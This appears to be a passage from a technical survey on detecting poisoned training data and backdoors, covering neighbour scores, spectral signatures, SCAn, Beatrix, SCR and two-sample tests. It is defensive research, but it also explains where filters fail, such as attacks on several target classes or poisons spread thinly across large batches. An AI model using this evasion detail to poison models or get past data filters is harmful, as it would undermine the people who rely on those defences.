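- a smaller and a larger version of DINOv2, a public image network that learned from images without labels. Dey and Islam froze both, meaning that they did no further training on them.

The main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random ranking gives 0.5.

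On the dog-to-cat attack, neighbour disagreement had an AUROC of 0.546 in the features trained on poisoned labels, hardly better than chance. Its AUROC was 0.967 in the smaller frozen network's features and 0.995 in the features trained on correct labels. On average, about 22,000 of the 48,500 clean images ranked above a poisoned image in the features trained on poisoned labels, compared with about 1,600 in the frozen network's features and about 240 in the features trained on correct labels.

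AUROC measures the whole ranking, but a filter deletes only the highest-ranked examples. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends more on those examples. It is roughly the average precision as the defender works down the list, and a random ranking would score 0.03 here.

| AUPRC, dog to cat | Poisoned labels | Frozen, smaller | Frozen, larger | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
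| Neighbour disagreement | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Neighbour similarity | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Centre margin | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Trimmed centre margin | 0.04 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

The features matter most, but once they are good enough the formula matters too. Dey and Islam conclude that the feature space determines how well detection works, not the statistic. That is certainly true of the first column, where no formula helps, but less true of the frozen features, where switching from neighbour disagreement to the trimmed centre margin doubles the AUPRC. AUROC doesn't show this improvement, as it is slightly higher for neighbour disagreement (0.967) than for the trimmed margin (0.951). One reason neighbour disagreement does worse among the highest-scoring images is that with 20 neighbours it can take only 21 values. In this attack 156 images tied for the highest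 score, which leaves no basis for choosing which of them to delete first.

The pattern was the same but less extreme for the truck-to-deer attack, where the AUPRC was 0.22 to 0.27 in the poisoned features and 0.61 to 0.98 in those of the smaller frozen network.

Dey and Islam also used the trimmed margin to delete about 6% of the images, then trained a new classifier on the rest. The success rate of the truck-to-deer attack fell from 99.7% to 0.2%, and that of the dog-to-cat attack fell from 94.7% to 24.3%. On dog-to-cat, confident learning run on the same frozen features had a slightly higher AUROC than the trimmed margin but about half the AUPRC. When both methods deleted the same number of images, the attack success rate was 67.3% with confident learning and 25.7% with the trimmed margin.

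Zhu and colleagues had already made a similar comparison for ordinary labelling mistakes. They used CIFAR-10 images labelled by crowd workers, with about 16% of the labels wrong, and measured success by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 100 when both are perfect. A neighbour vote scored 56 when it compared the outputs of a network trained on those labels, and 82 when it compared features from a network trained without labels. *SEI-SHIELD* (2026) applies the neighbour score to radio signals instead of photographs, again with features learned without labels, to find recordings attributed to the wrong transmitter.

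### How training on wrong labels hides them

A classifier's last layer can only separate classes that already lie apart in its features. If a photograph of a dog is labelled "cat", training therefore changes the earlier layers until the photograph's features lie among those of cats. Its nearest neighbours are then cats and the closest class centre is the cat centre, so the label looks correct. The scores are computed correctly, but from features that no longer describe what the photograph shows.

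The classifier trained on correct labels rules out another explanation, that this kind of network simply produces poor features for finding wrong labels. It had the same design and was trained on the same images, and its features were nearly perfect for the task. But a defender couldn't expect to match its 0.995, because the network had learned the true label of every image it was then used to check, and a defender who had those labels wouldn't need a filter.

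Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, followed the process over time in an image network that already had good features from earlier training. They trained it further on crowd workers' labels for CIFAR-10. In the sample they checked, 39.4% of these labels were wrong. The table gives the share of labels that each check flagged after 2 and after 40 passes through the data.

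| Check | After 2 passes | After 40 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicts another class | 39.5% | 0.6% |
| Another class centre fits better | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Most of ten neighbours disagree | 45.0% | 9.0% |
| Gradient pattern fits another class better | 38.8% | 28.9% |

By the end, the network had learned 99% of the wrong labels. Li and colleagues also looked at which other class lay nearest to each mislabelled image in the final features. Across their experiments, it was the true class for at most 8% of these images. In CIFAR-10, a random pick from the other nine classes would be right 11% of the time, so training had pushed the images away from their true class in particular.

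This suggests scoring the data early. The loss separated right from wrong labels with an AUROC of 0.980 after 2 passes, compared with 0.757 after 40. But a network also mispredicts many correctly labeled examples before it has learned them. On CIFAR-100 with no wrong labels, the same checks flagged about 9% or 10% of the images after 2 passes.

The table's last row is a partial exception to the rule that features matter more than formulas, because it comes from the same fully trained network. An example's gradient lists how much each parameter would have to change to reduce the loss on that example. Li and colleagues take the absolute value of each entry and divide by the total, which leaves a pattern of where the network would change. They average these patterns within each class. Then they relabel each example as the other class whose average pattern is most similar to its own, and recompute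 its pattern. They flag the example if its new pattern fits the new class better than its old pattern fit the old class.

The method works because a parameter's gradient combines the content passing through the network with an error signal that depends on the label. The error signal shrinks as the network learns a wrong label, but dividing by the total cancels this out. Without this division, the AUROC after 40 passes was 0.784 instead of 0.965.

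The choice of layers also matters. Averaged over eleven sets of image labels, the same method had an AUROC of 0.654 when it used only the network's final features and output, and 0.958 when it used the last four blocks of layers. Training changes the earlier layers less, so part of the improvement comes, in effect, from using better features. On text, the method averaged 0.723, though the other scores that used only the final model did worse. These tests used human mistakes and artificially altered labels, and an attacker who selects examples might be harder to catch.

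*Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) also uses a network trained on the suspect labels. It reduces the noise in the features, then looks for outliers from a bell-shaped distribution. It reports finding a larger share of the wrong labels than confident learning does.

### Choosing the features

Features can be unsuitable even when the network that produces them was never trained on the suspect labels. Zhu and colleagues applied one neighbour-based score to crowd workers' labels, using features from networks that were trained differently. The table gives the F1 for six of these networks.

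| What the network learned from | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with correct labels | 98 | 61 |
| CIFAR-10 images without labels | 83 | 68 |
| CIFAR-100 with correct labels | 60 | 93 |
| CIFAR-100 images without labels | 60 | 75 |
| ImageNet, a large labelled photo collection | 80 | 77 |
| Web images and their captions (CLIP) | 87 | 79 |

A network does best on the classes it was trained to tell apart, and training on many kinds of images is a good substitute. Very specific training can hurt performance on other classes. On CIFAR-100, a network trained with correct CIFAR-10 labels did worse than one trained on the same images without labels.

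Dey and Islam raise this as the main limitation of their result. Their frozen network was already very good at CIFAR-10, classifying 96.3% of test images correctly by their nearest neighbours. It never saw the suspect labels, but it had learned from web images that look much like the ones in the test. For medical scans, satellite images or pictures of factory parts, similar examples may not end up near each other, and Dey and Islam didn't test any of these. Their experiment also covers only one dataset, one type of classifier and one working trigger.

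Frozen features can make some detectors worse. Activation clustering ignores how well an example's label fits. It splits the features of all examples with one label into two groups and treats the smaller group as suspicious. On the images labelled "cat" in the dog-to-cat attack, its AUROC was 0.903 with features from the poisoned network and 0.122 with frozen features. Dey and Islam explain that the poisoned network creates a separate group while it learns the backdoor, whereas the frozen network has learned no backdoor. In the frozen features, the two groups were almost the same size, 47.7% and 52.3%.

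They say this split reveals nothing about the poison, but 0.122 is far below chance, so most of the poisons must have landed on the side the method considers clean. Their conclusion about features applies to scores that compare an example with its label, not to methods that look for unusual groups within a class.

Some clean-label poisons also require different features. In a feature collision, for example, the attacker slightly alters a picture of a frog until a particular network gives it nearly the same features as a chosen picture of an aeroplane. In that network's features, the picture then lies among aeroplanes but has the label "frog", and a neighbour vote detects this mismatch. Peri and colleagues caught 799 of 800 such poisons while deleting 0.6% of the clean images, using features from a network trained only on clean data. An unrelated frozen network might well place the altered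 picture among the frogs, in which case a neighbour vote would miss it.

Other clean-label attacks don't move the final features so predictably. In *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024) give the example of gradient matching, in which the attacker alters images so that training on them changes the model in the same way as training on the target image with the wrong label. Their filter therefore uses features from many layers. At each of the network's normalisation layers, it records the average and variance of the signals that an image produces. It does the same for each class as a whole, and deletes an image if its values are closer to those of another class than to those of its own. The class averages are computed from the suspect data, including the poisons. De Gaspari and colleagues report that the poisons this filter misses are mostly ones that failed to affect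 the model. The method needs a well-trained network to supply the features.

### What a trusted reference would add

Dey and Islam's scores use no trusted labels, so they compute each class centre from data that includes the poisoned examples. In the dog-to-cat attack, about 6,500 images were labelled "cat", and 1,499 of them (23%) were not cats. Dropping the 20% of the class furthest from its centre removes only some of these mislabelled images, along with some real cats. Centres computed from a trusted reference set would include no mislabelled images, however many labels the attacker flipped. Dey and Islam didn't test this, since their defender has no trusted labels.

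The drawback is that a reference set with 30 images per class may be large enough to give a usable class centre, but it is a poor source of neighbours. With k = 20, even an ordinary dog image would need two-thirds of the trusted dogs among its neighbours for all 20 to be dogs. In the full dataset, the 20 nearest images are drawn from 50,000, so they are likely to be much more similar to it, and 97% of the labels are right. A neighbour vote may therefore work better with the suspect labels than with the trusted set, unless the flipped labels are concentrated in one region, where mislabelled neighbours can support each other's wrong labels.

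A reference also helps a defender choose the score threshold, and Dey and Islam measured the effect. Centre margins above 0.5 are so rare that a filter with that threshold caught only 0.2% of the dog-to-cat poisons. With 1,000 trusted images, a defender can instead set the threshold at the score that only 5% of them exceed, and this caught 92.2%. For neighbour disagreement, the same change raised the share of poisons caught from 67.7% to 81.9%.

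Finally, trusted labels let a defender check the features before relying on them, by scoring each trusted example against the rest of the reference, as SCR does to set its thresholds. If many of these correctly labelled examples seem to fit another class better, the network doesn't separate the classes well enough, and a high score on new data is weak evidence of poison. This test would take little work to run on the medical scans and satellite images that concern Dey and Islam.

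## Finding a shift shared by many examples of one class

A high score for one example is often weak evidence of poison, because an unusual clean photograph can score just as high. But poisoned examples that plant the same backdoor usually have something in common, such as a trigger, and training tends to shift their features in a similar direction. A filter can look for this shared shift among the examples with one label, even if none looks odd alone.

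### Why weak signs add up

Suppose a network represents each photograph as 512 numbers. Among clean photographs of a class, each number varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. Of the 5,000 photographs with this label, 500 are poisons, and the trigger shifts each poison by 4 in the same direction in feature space.

Distance from the centre of the clean photographs barely distinguishes poisons from clean photographs. The squared distance averages 512 for clean photographs and 528 for poisons, with a standard deviation of about 32 in each group. Along the direction of the shift alone, clean photographs average 0 and poisons average 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. A cut-off at 2 would catch about 98% of the poisons and flag about 2% of the clean photographs, because this measurement excludes the variation in the other 511 directions.

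The defender doesn't know the direction of the shift and can't find it from a single poison, but can find it from the whole class. Let ε be the share of poisons and Δ the difference between the average poison and the average clean example. Mixing the two groups adds ε(1 − ε)|Δ|² to the variance in the direction of Δ. Here the variance rises from 1 to 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 16, or 2.44. In a clean class of this size, the most variable direction would have a variance of only about 1.7 by chance, so the shift is detectable. With 50 poisons instead of 500, the variance would be 1.16, too small to distinguish the same shift from chance.

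### Earlier detectors

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned this idea into a filter. They train a network on the suspect data, find the direction in which the features with one label vary most, and delete the examples furthest out along it. They prove that this direction separates poisoned from clean examples if |Δ|² is at least 6σ²/ε, where Δ is the shift between the two groups' means, σ² is the largest variance within either group, and ε is the fraction of examples that are poisoned. The proof therefore requires a shift of 7.7 standard deviations when 10% of the examples are poisoned, and 24.5 when 1% are, although smaller shifts may also work. In CIFAR-10 tests with 500 poisons added to a class of 5,000 images, at most 7 poisons remained after filtering.

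The method didn't work on raw pixels. It needs a network that has learned the backdoor, because learning it amplifies the trigger's effect on the features. Dey and Islam found the opposite for scores that compare an example with its label, where training on the poisoned labels hid the poison.

Activation clustering also uses the poisoned network, and it splits both clean and poisoned classes into two groups. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes three ways to decide whether a split indicates poison: comparing the sizes of the groups, measuring how well separated they are, or training a new model without one group and seeing how it classifies that group. If the new model classifies most of a group labeled "speed limit" as stop signs, the group is probably poison.

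The direction of greatest variation may be one in which clean images differ a lot. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that the spectral method failed with between about 64 and 256 poisons per 5,000 images, although 125 were enough to give the attack a 63% success rate. SPECTRE estimates how the clean features vary, using statistics that a minority of poisons can't distort much, and rescales the features so that clean examples vary equally in every direction. A small shift then stands out if clean images originally varied little in that direction. The score combines several directions, because an attacker can give groups of poisons different one-pixel triggers and later use all the pixels together. The defender must estimate the number of poisons, and that estimate determines how many examples SPECTRE deletes.

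SCAn uses a clean reference set to detect poisons that lie among the genuine examples. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, created such poisons with an attack called TaCT. Besides the usual poisons, the attacker puts the trigger on images from other classes and leaves their labels correct. The model then learns that the trigger matters only on images from one source class, so the poisons' features depend on the rest of the image as well as the trigger. SCAn treats each feature vector as a class average plus some variation, and assumes that the variation follows the same distribution in every class. It tests whether two groups fit a class much better than one. On traffic signs, at a setting that caught 95% of the classes attacked with TaCT, activation clustering raised false alarms on 77.5% of clean classes and SCAn on 0.15%.

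SCAn looks for a difference between averages, which can be small if every image has its own trigger. In *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that SCAn's F1 for finding the attacked traffic-sign class was 36.9 against such an attack and 96.2 against ordinary triggers. Their detector, Beatrix, also uses products of features, so it can detect that two features are active together unusually often even if each has a normal average. With 30 clean images per class, it reached an F1 of 91.1.

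### How SCR works

SCR, the filter that rebuilds each example from clean references, removes much of the ordinary variation before it looks for a shared shift. Yang and colleagues describe the following procedure:

1. Train a classifier on the suspect data. Use one of its late layers to compute features hᵢ for every suspect example and every trusted reference.
2. Rebuild each suspect example as a weighted average of the references with the same label. The weights αⱼ can't be negative and must add up to 1. SCR chooses them to minimise |hᵢ − Σ αⱼhⱼ|² + λ Σ αⱼ², where the second term discourages relying on only a few references.
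3. Subtract the rebuilt features from the real ones. This leaves the residual, rᵢ = hᵢ − Σ αⱼhⱼ.
4. Within each class, model the residuals as a mixture of two groups, one centred on zero and the other on an unknown shift u. Both have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating how likely each residual is to belong to the shifted group and recalculating the group's size and its shift.
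5. Calculate the strength of each class's shift, U = |u| / √d, where d is the number of features. Subtract the median strength across classes, then divide by the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the classes from that median. Only classes that score above 10 go on to the next step.
6. In these classes, score each example by how far its residual extends in the direction of the shift: sᵢ = u · rᵢ / |u|.
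7. Score each left-out reference in the same way, use these scores to set the threshold, and delete the examples above it.

An example with two features shows why the direction matters. Suppose the three reference dogs lie at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 2), and ignore the λ term. SCR can rebuild any point inside this triangle exactly. An unusual clean dog at (7, 0) is closest to (4, 0), so its residual is (3, 0). A poison at (2, 5) is closest to (2, 2), so its residual is (0, 3). Both residuals have the same length. But if the residuals of hundreds of other poisons also point roughly upwards, the fitted shift points upwards too, and the poison scores 3 while the unusual dog scores 0.

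The class comparison uses medians because an attacked class would distort an average. Suppose the shift strengths of ten classes are 0.08, 0.09, 0.09, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.11, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.50. The median is 0.10 and the MAD is 0.01, so the last class scores 40 and no other class scores above 2. But the last class is only 2.8 standard deviations above the mean, and no value among ten can be more than 2.85 standard deviations from their mean, however extreme it is.

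### Results

Yang and colleagues tested SCR against twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine each on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with 30 clean references per class. They left three clean-label attacks out of the CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet tests because their success rates there didn't reach 80%. SCR's average false-positive rates were 1.96% on CIFAR-10, 0.43% on CIFAR-100 and 0.23% on Tiny ImageNet. It deleted nothing from the unpoisoned versions because no class passed the screening. The table gives the average true-positive rates for SCR and three older methods.

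| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| SPECTRE, given the target class and number of poisons | 86.0% | 65.6% | 66.1% |
| Beatrix | 81.2% | 37.4% | 53.7% |
| SCAn | 40.0% | 65.9% | 65.7% |

SCR's lowest true-positive rate in any test was 98.2%. The older methods' results are less certain because they can depend heavily on the setup. Tang and colleagues reported that SCAn found 99.5% of the attacked classes in CIFAR-10 with no false alarms, in tests with 1,000 TaCT poisons and 1,500 cover images. When Yang and colleagues later tested SCAn with the same numbers of poisons and cover images, it failed to identify the attacked class. One difference is that SCAn had 1,000 clean images in the first test and 300 in the second.

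SCR's false-positive rates are lower than they would be for the attacked class alone, because they are calculated over the whole dataset's clean images, while SCR deletes images only from classes that pass the screening. On CIFAR-100, the 0.43% rate is about 210 clean images, and each class has only 500 images. If only the attacked class passed, SCR deleted about two-fifths of its clean images. On Tiny ImageNet, the 0.56% rate under TaCT is about 560 images, more than a class contains, so at least one clean class must sometimes have passed too.

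Deleting the flagged images still removed the backdoors. After retraining, the average attack success rate was below 1% on all three datasets. When Yang and colleagues instead deleted the same number of images from each class at random, the rate stayed between 60% and 94%. Overall accuracy barely changed, but the CIFAR-100 models correctly classified 86.3% of clean test images from the target class, compared with 89.9% when only the poisons were removed.

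### Why SCR screens whole classes

Yang and colleagues also replaced or removed individual steps. Each cell below gives the average true-positive rate, then the average false-positive rate.

| Change to SCR | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the references' average | 90.5% / 0.6% | 77.5% / 0.0% | 44.4% / 0.0% |
| Subtract the nearest reference | 18.1% / 0.2% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
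| Score by the residual's length | 70.2% / 0.7% | 16.0% / 0.0% | 25.5% / 0.0% |
| Skip the class screening | 99.8% / 47.1% | 99.9% / 56.2% | 99.8% / 63.0% |

Without class screening, SCR finds the same poisons but also flags about half or more of the clean images, even though the threshold is meant to flag only 1%. Yang and colleagues explain that SCR always fits a shift, even in a clean class. It fits the shift's direction to the images under inspection but not to the reference images, so the inspected images tend to score higher. The threshold is set from the lower reference scores, so many clean images exceed it.

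Another cause may be error in the average of the references. In the earlier example with 512 features, the average of 30 references would lie about √(512/30), or 4.1 standard deviations, from the true centre of the class. If SCR subtracted this average from every new image, all the clean images would appear shifted by that amount in the opposite direction. A left-out reference would show almost no such shift, because it helped to pull the average off centre. With 30 references, the threshold is 2.5 standard deviations above their average score, so most clean images would exceed it. SCR's fitted weights should reduce this error, but probably don't remove it.

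Every class has an error of this kind, so it would be hard to choose a fixed limit on the strength of the shift. Comparing the classes cancels out the part of the error they share. The comparison doesn't correct the scores inside a class that passes, which may be why SCR deletes so many clean images from such a class.

### When several classes are attacked

SCR assumes that the attacker has one target class. Suppose the attacker poisons six of the ten classes in the earlier example, raising their shift strengths to between 0.46 and 0.54 while the other four stay near 0.10. The median is then about 0.47 and the MAD about 0.06, so no attacked class scores much above 1 and SCR would delete nothing. Yang and colleagues leave attacks with several targets to future work.

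The same comparison can't work with only two classes, as in a spam filter. Both classes are equally far from the median, so the one with the larger shift scores 1 however strong the shift is.

SCAn and Beatrix also compare classes using the MAD, and both papers test attacks with several targets. With clean data equal to 1% of the training set, SCAn began to miss attacked classes when the attacker used eight or more triggers, each with its own target. With 18%, it could handle attacks on 21 of the 43 traffic-sign classes, but more clean data helps only while fewer than half of the classes are attacked. Attacking more classes also has drawbacks for the attacker. On a dataset with 1,000 classes, targeting more than half of them reduced the attack success rate from 99.3% to 58.4% and the model's ordinary accuracy by about five points.

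Ma and colleagues tested an attack that targets every class at once. Comparing classes with each other stopped working, but most attacked classes still had much larger raw test statistics than the clean classes in a model with only one target class. They conclude that Beatrix can still detect the attack, but a defender would need to know what values to expect from a clean model.

SCR also relies on the poisons sharing a mechanism, though not necessarily an identical trigger. It detected every poison in a CIFAR-10 attack that gave each image its own invisible trigger. But it fits only one shift per class, and the twelve attacks didn't include the split one-pixel triggers that Hayase and colleagues used to spread poisons over several directions. In every test in the main comparison, poisons also made up about 9% or more of the images with the target label, so these results don't show how well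 SCR would work at 1% to 5%, where the spectral method failed.

Finally, the defender needs all the training data and control over training. SCR must train a classifier on the suspect data before filtering it, and the defender must then train again on what remains.

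## Statistical tests on a whole batch

Unlike SCR, a two-sample test does not need a classifier trained on the suspect data. It compares the batch directly with the trusted reference and produces one result for the whole batch. It can detect poisons that share no trigger, as long as they change how often some combination of content and label occurs.

### The chi-square test on the invoice batch

In the invoice attack, the reference predicts 100, 100, 400 and 400 emails in the four cells of the table, and the poisoned batch has 50, 150, 450 and 350. Assume for now that the defender knows the reference frequencies exactly. The chi-square statistic squares each gap, divides it by the expected count and adds up the results:

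50²/100 + 50²/100 + 50²/400 + 50²/400 = 62.5

Clean batches also have gaps by chance. The four counts must add up to 1,000, so only three of them can vary freely (three "degrees of freedom"). The statistic therefore averages 3 for clean batches, and a defender who raises an alarm above 7.81 will get false alarms on 5% of them. The statistic would reach 62.5 for a clean batch less than once in a trillion times, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the missing 50 emails.

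Now suppose the attacker changes a smaller share s of the labels in a batch of n emails, again keeping both totals fixed. Each count moves by ns/2, which adds this much to the statistic:

(ns/2)² × (1/(0.1n) + 1/(0.1n) + 1/(0.4n) + 1/(0.4n)) = 6.25 × n × s²

The signal must be about 10.9 for the statistic to exceed 7.81 with a probability of 80%. In a batch of 1,000 emails, it reaches that size when the attacker changes 42 labels, or 4.2%. If the attacker changes only 1% of the labels, the defender needs about 17,400 emails to have the same chance of detecting the attack.

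The signal depends on the square of s, so an attacker who halves the share of changed labels forces the defender to collect four times as many emails. An 80% chance of detection requires about 1.3 × √n changed labels, a number that grows much more slowly than the batch.

### What a finite reference costs

A real reference set has chance variation too. With m reference emails and n emails in the batch, this shrinks the signal to roughly m/(m + n) of its former size. If the reference also has 1,000 emails, the two-sample chi-square test gives 32.9 for the invoice attack instead of 62.5. The table shows what share of labels must be changed for the test to detect the change 80% of the time.

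| Emails in the batch | Exact frequencies | Reference of 1,000 emails |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.2% (42 labels) | 5.9% |
| 10,000 | 1.3% (132 labels) | 4.4% |
| 100,000 | 0.42% (418 labels) | 4.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.13% (1,321 labels) | 4.2% |

Once the batch is much larger than the reference set, adding more emails to the batch hardly helps. SCR's 30 references per class would be 60 emails here, and the limit would stay at about 17% however large the batch. A reference set that works for scoring single examples can be far too small for this kind of test.

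If the defender treats the frequencies in a reference set of 1,000 emails as exact and keeps the cut-off at 7.81, about 27% of clean batches of 1,000 emails raise an alarm. With 300 reference emails, about 61% do.

A large batch also makes it easier to hide an attack that needs only a fixed number of poisons. Even with exact frequencies, the test reliably detects 250 changed labels only in batches of up to about 36,000 emails. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough regardless of the amount of clean text. Those poisons didn't work by changing labels, but any rare change is similarly hard to detect in a large batch. Dividing the data into smaller batches helps if the poisons are concentrated in a few of them, but not if the attacker spreads the poisons evenly.

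The factor of 6.25 depends on how common the cells are. If "invoice" appeared in 2% of emails instead of 20%, the factor would be about 51, and 15 changed labels in 1,000 emails would be enough. So an attack on a rarer feature is easier to detect, if the defender is counting that feature. But testing thousands of words separately produces more false alarms.

### Comparing similarities instead of counts

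Counting works only when there are few cells. With 1,000 cells instead of four, the signal would have to be about 116 instead of 10.9. Features from a neural network rarely repeat exactly, so almost every example would fall in its own cell.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids cells by using a kernel, a function k that measures how similar two examples are:

MMD² = average k within the reference + average k within the batch − 2 × average k between the two

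If both sets come from the same distribution, a batch example is about as similar to the reference as to the rest of its batch, and MMD² is close to zero. For the invoice emails, let k be 1 for two emails in the same cell and 0 otherwise. MMD² is then 0.34 + 0.35 − 2 × 0.34, or 0.01. This equals the sum of the squared gaps between the two sets' cell frequencies, 4 × 0.05². Unlike chi-square, MMD² doesn't divide by the expected frequency, so it gives gaps in rare cells no extra weight.

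The name maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) comes from an equivalent definition, which *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) sets out. A function f that assigns a number to each example can have a different average in each of the two distributions. MMD is the largest difference that any f can produce, where the kernel limits how large and how jagged f may be. The paper also gives an estimate that leaves out each example's similarity to itself, which would otherwise make small sets look more different than they are.

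Sen, Alfeld and colleagues (2018), in *Training Set Camouflage*, applied MMD to content and labels together, in a detector that they built as the opponent for an attack of their own. It works as follows:

1. A neural network turns each image into 2,048 numbers. For text, the detector averages word vectors into 300 numbers.
2. The detector appends one more number for the label, which is 0 for one class and c for the other. It sets c to the largest distance between two examples with the same label.
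3. It measures similarity with a Gaussian kernel, k = exp(−distance² / 2σ²), where σ is the median distance between examples in the reference.
4. It computes the MMD between the batch and the reference, and flags the batch if the result reaches a threshold.

The appended number lets the test detect changed labels. Without it, changing only the labels in a batch would leave the MMD exactly the same. The number places two examples with identical content but different labels a distance c apart. If c is twice σ, their similarity is exp(−2), or about 0.14, instead of 1. A single number works only for two classes. If a defender numbered ten classes from 0 to 9, classes 3 and 4 would count as more alike than classes 3 and 9 only because of the arbitrary numbering, so each class needs its own coordinate.

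### Setting the cut-off for MMD

Sen and colleagues take their threshold from a general bound on how far a measured MMD can stray from the true one. With n reference examples, m batch examples, a kernel that never exceeds 1 and a false-positive rate of α, it is

T = 2 × (1/√n + 1/√m) + √(2 × (n + m)/(n × m) × ln(1/α))

This holds for any distribution, but that generality makes the test very cautious. With 1,000 emails in each set and α at 5%, T is 0.236. The invoice attack's MMD is √0.01, or 0.1, so the test would miss it, although chi-square detects it easily. Each set would need about 5,600 emails to bring the threshold below 0.1. Some batches in their experiments contained only two examples. With a reference set of 1,200, the threshold for such a batch is about 3.2, but an MMD with this kernel can never exceed 1.42, so no batch of two could have raised an alarm.

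A permutation test gives a much tighter cut-off. The defender mixes the two sets, splits them at random many times, and recomputes the MMD for each split. The p-value is the share of random splits with an MMD at least as large as the original, and the defender raises an alarm if it is below 5%. For the invoice emails, MMD² would average about 0.0013 across random splits and would hardly ever reach 0.01.

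Random splitting is valid only if the examples are independent of each other. Suppose a clean batch of 1,000 emails consists of 250 different emails, each in four copies. Its proportions vary by chance as much as those of a batch of 250, but the test assumes the smaller variation expected in a batch of 1,000. The chi-square statistic is therefore four times as large as it should be, and the test would flag 58% of such batches at the 5% cut-off. Removing duplicates solves the problem for exact copies, but not for related examples such as ten reviews of the same product or a hundred frames from one video.

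Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021) ran into this problem in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*. They used MMD to detect adversarial images, which an attacker alters to make a finished model misclassify them. Some of their sets contained four altered versions of each photograph, and the ordinary test raised too many false alarms on these sets. They replaced the random splits with a "wild bootstrap", which multiplies the examples' contributions by correlated random numbers. This brought the false-alarm rate back to normal.

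### Features for a batch test

Gao and colleagues also confirmed that MMD with an ordinary Gaussian kernel failed to detect altered CIFAR-10 images. Their own version, which did much better with sets of 500 images, takes features from the second-to-last layer of a classifier trained on natural images, then tunes the kernel on part of the data to make the test as sensitive as possible. *USAD* (2026) describes using features from this layer as the existing practice for this task. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026), which uses MMD to find changes in malware over time, notes that two-sample tests can give different results in different feature spaces.

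Dey and Islam found that training on wrong labels hides them, which makes choosing features harder for poisoned labels than for altered images. Testing many examples together doesn't undo this, so the features should come from a network that hasn't trained on the batch. Using fewer features may also help, since Sen and colleagues note that MMD is stronger with fewer dimensions and larger samples.

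### Training a classifier to tell the two sets apart

Instead of choosing a kernel, a defender can train a classifier to find the difference. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure:

1. Tag every reference example 0 and every batch example 1, using equal numbers of each.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the tag.
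4. Measure its accuracy on the test part.
5. Compare the accuracy with 50%, which is what guessing would achieve.

To check labels against content, the classifier must receive both as input. If the batch and the reference set come from the same distribution, the classifier can't tell them apart, and its accuracy varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 1/(2√t), where t is the number of test examples. With 1,000 test examples, 5% of clean batches would give an accuracy above 52.6%.

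In the invoice example, the best rule is to guess "batch" for the two cells that grew and "reference" for the other two, which is right 55% of the time. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give a formula for a test's power, its probability of detecting a real difference. With 1,000 test examples, 55% accuracy gives 94% power. If the attacker changes only 1% of the labels, the best possible accuracy is 50.5%, and 80% power requires about 61,800 test examples, plus enough training examples to learn such a faint pattern. The chi-square test needs no training examples and would require about 69,800 emails in total, half of them in the reference.

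The classifier wastes data when the defender already knows which cells to count, but it can find patterns nobody listed. A more flexible classifier can find subtler patterns but needs more training examples, which leaves fewer for the test.

The classifier's predictions also show where the batch differs from the reference set, so the defender knows which examples to inspect. A well-trained classifier would give "invoice" emails labelled ham a 60% probability of coming from the batch, the highest of the four cells.

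In one of Lopez-Paz and Oquab's experiments, a small neural network distinguished papers on Bayesian methods from papers on deep learning. With 216 test examples, the test detected the difference between the two sets every time. But every paper in one set was of a different kind from those in the other, whereas a poisoned batch may be 99% clean.

*Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020) proves that testing a classifier's accuracy is equivalent to an MMD test with a kernel defined by the classifier. The paper's own method instead trains a neural network to serve as the kernel and make the test as powerful as possible.

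### Which distribution to test

All of these methods test the whole joint distribution, so they also respond to honest changes. *Distance and Kernel-Based Measures for Global and Local Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Testing* (2022) makes the general point that a test of equal joint distributions doesn't determine whether P(y given x) is equal, because P(x) may have changed. The table shows the results of four chi-square tests on the invoice attack and on two of the honest batches described earlier, one with a wave of spam and one with twice as many emails about invoices.

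| What the test compares with the reference | 5% cut-off | Invoice attack | More spam | More invoices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint distribution, P(x, y) | 7.81 | 62.5 | 160 | 250 |
| Labels given content, P(y given x) | 5.99 | 62.5 | 160 | 0 |
| Content given label, P(x given y) | 5.99 | 62.5 | 0 | 250 |
| Link between the word and the label | 3.84 | 62.5 | 0 | 0 |

The joint test gives both honest batches a higher value than the attack. It is the right choice only if the batch ought to match the reference in every respect, for example because the same contractor drew both from the same pool under the same instructions. The defender should test P(y given x) if the topics of incoming emails change but the labelling rules don't, and P(x given y) if the classes become more or less common but each still has the same kind of content.

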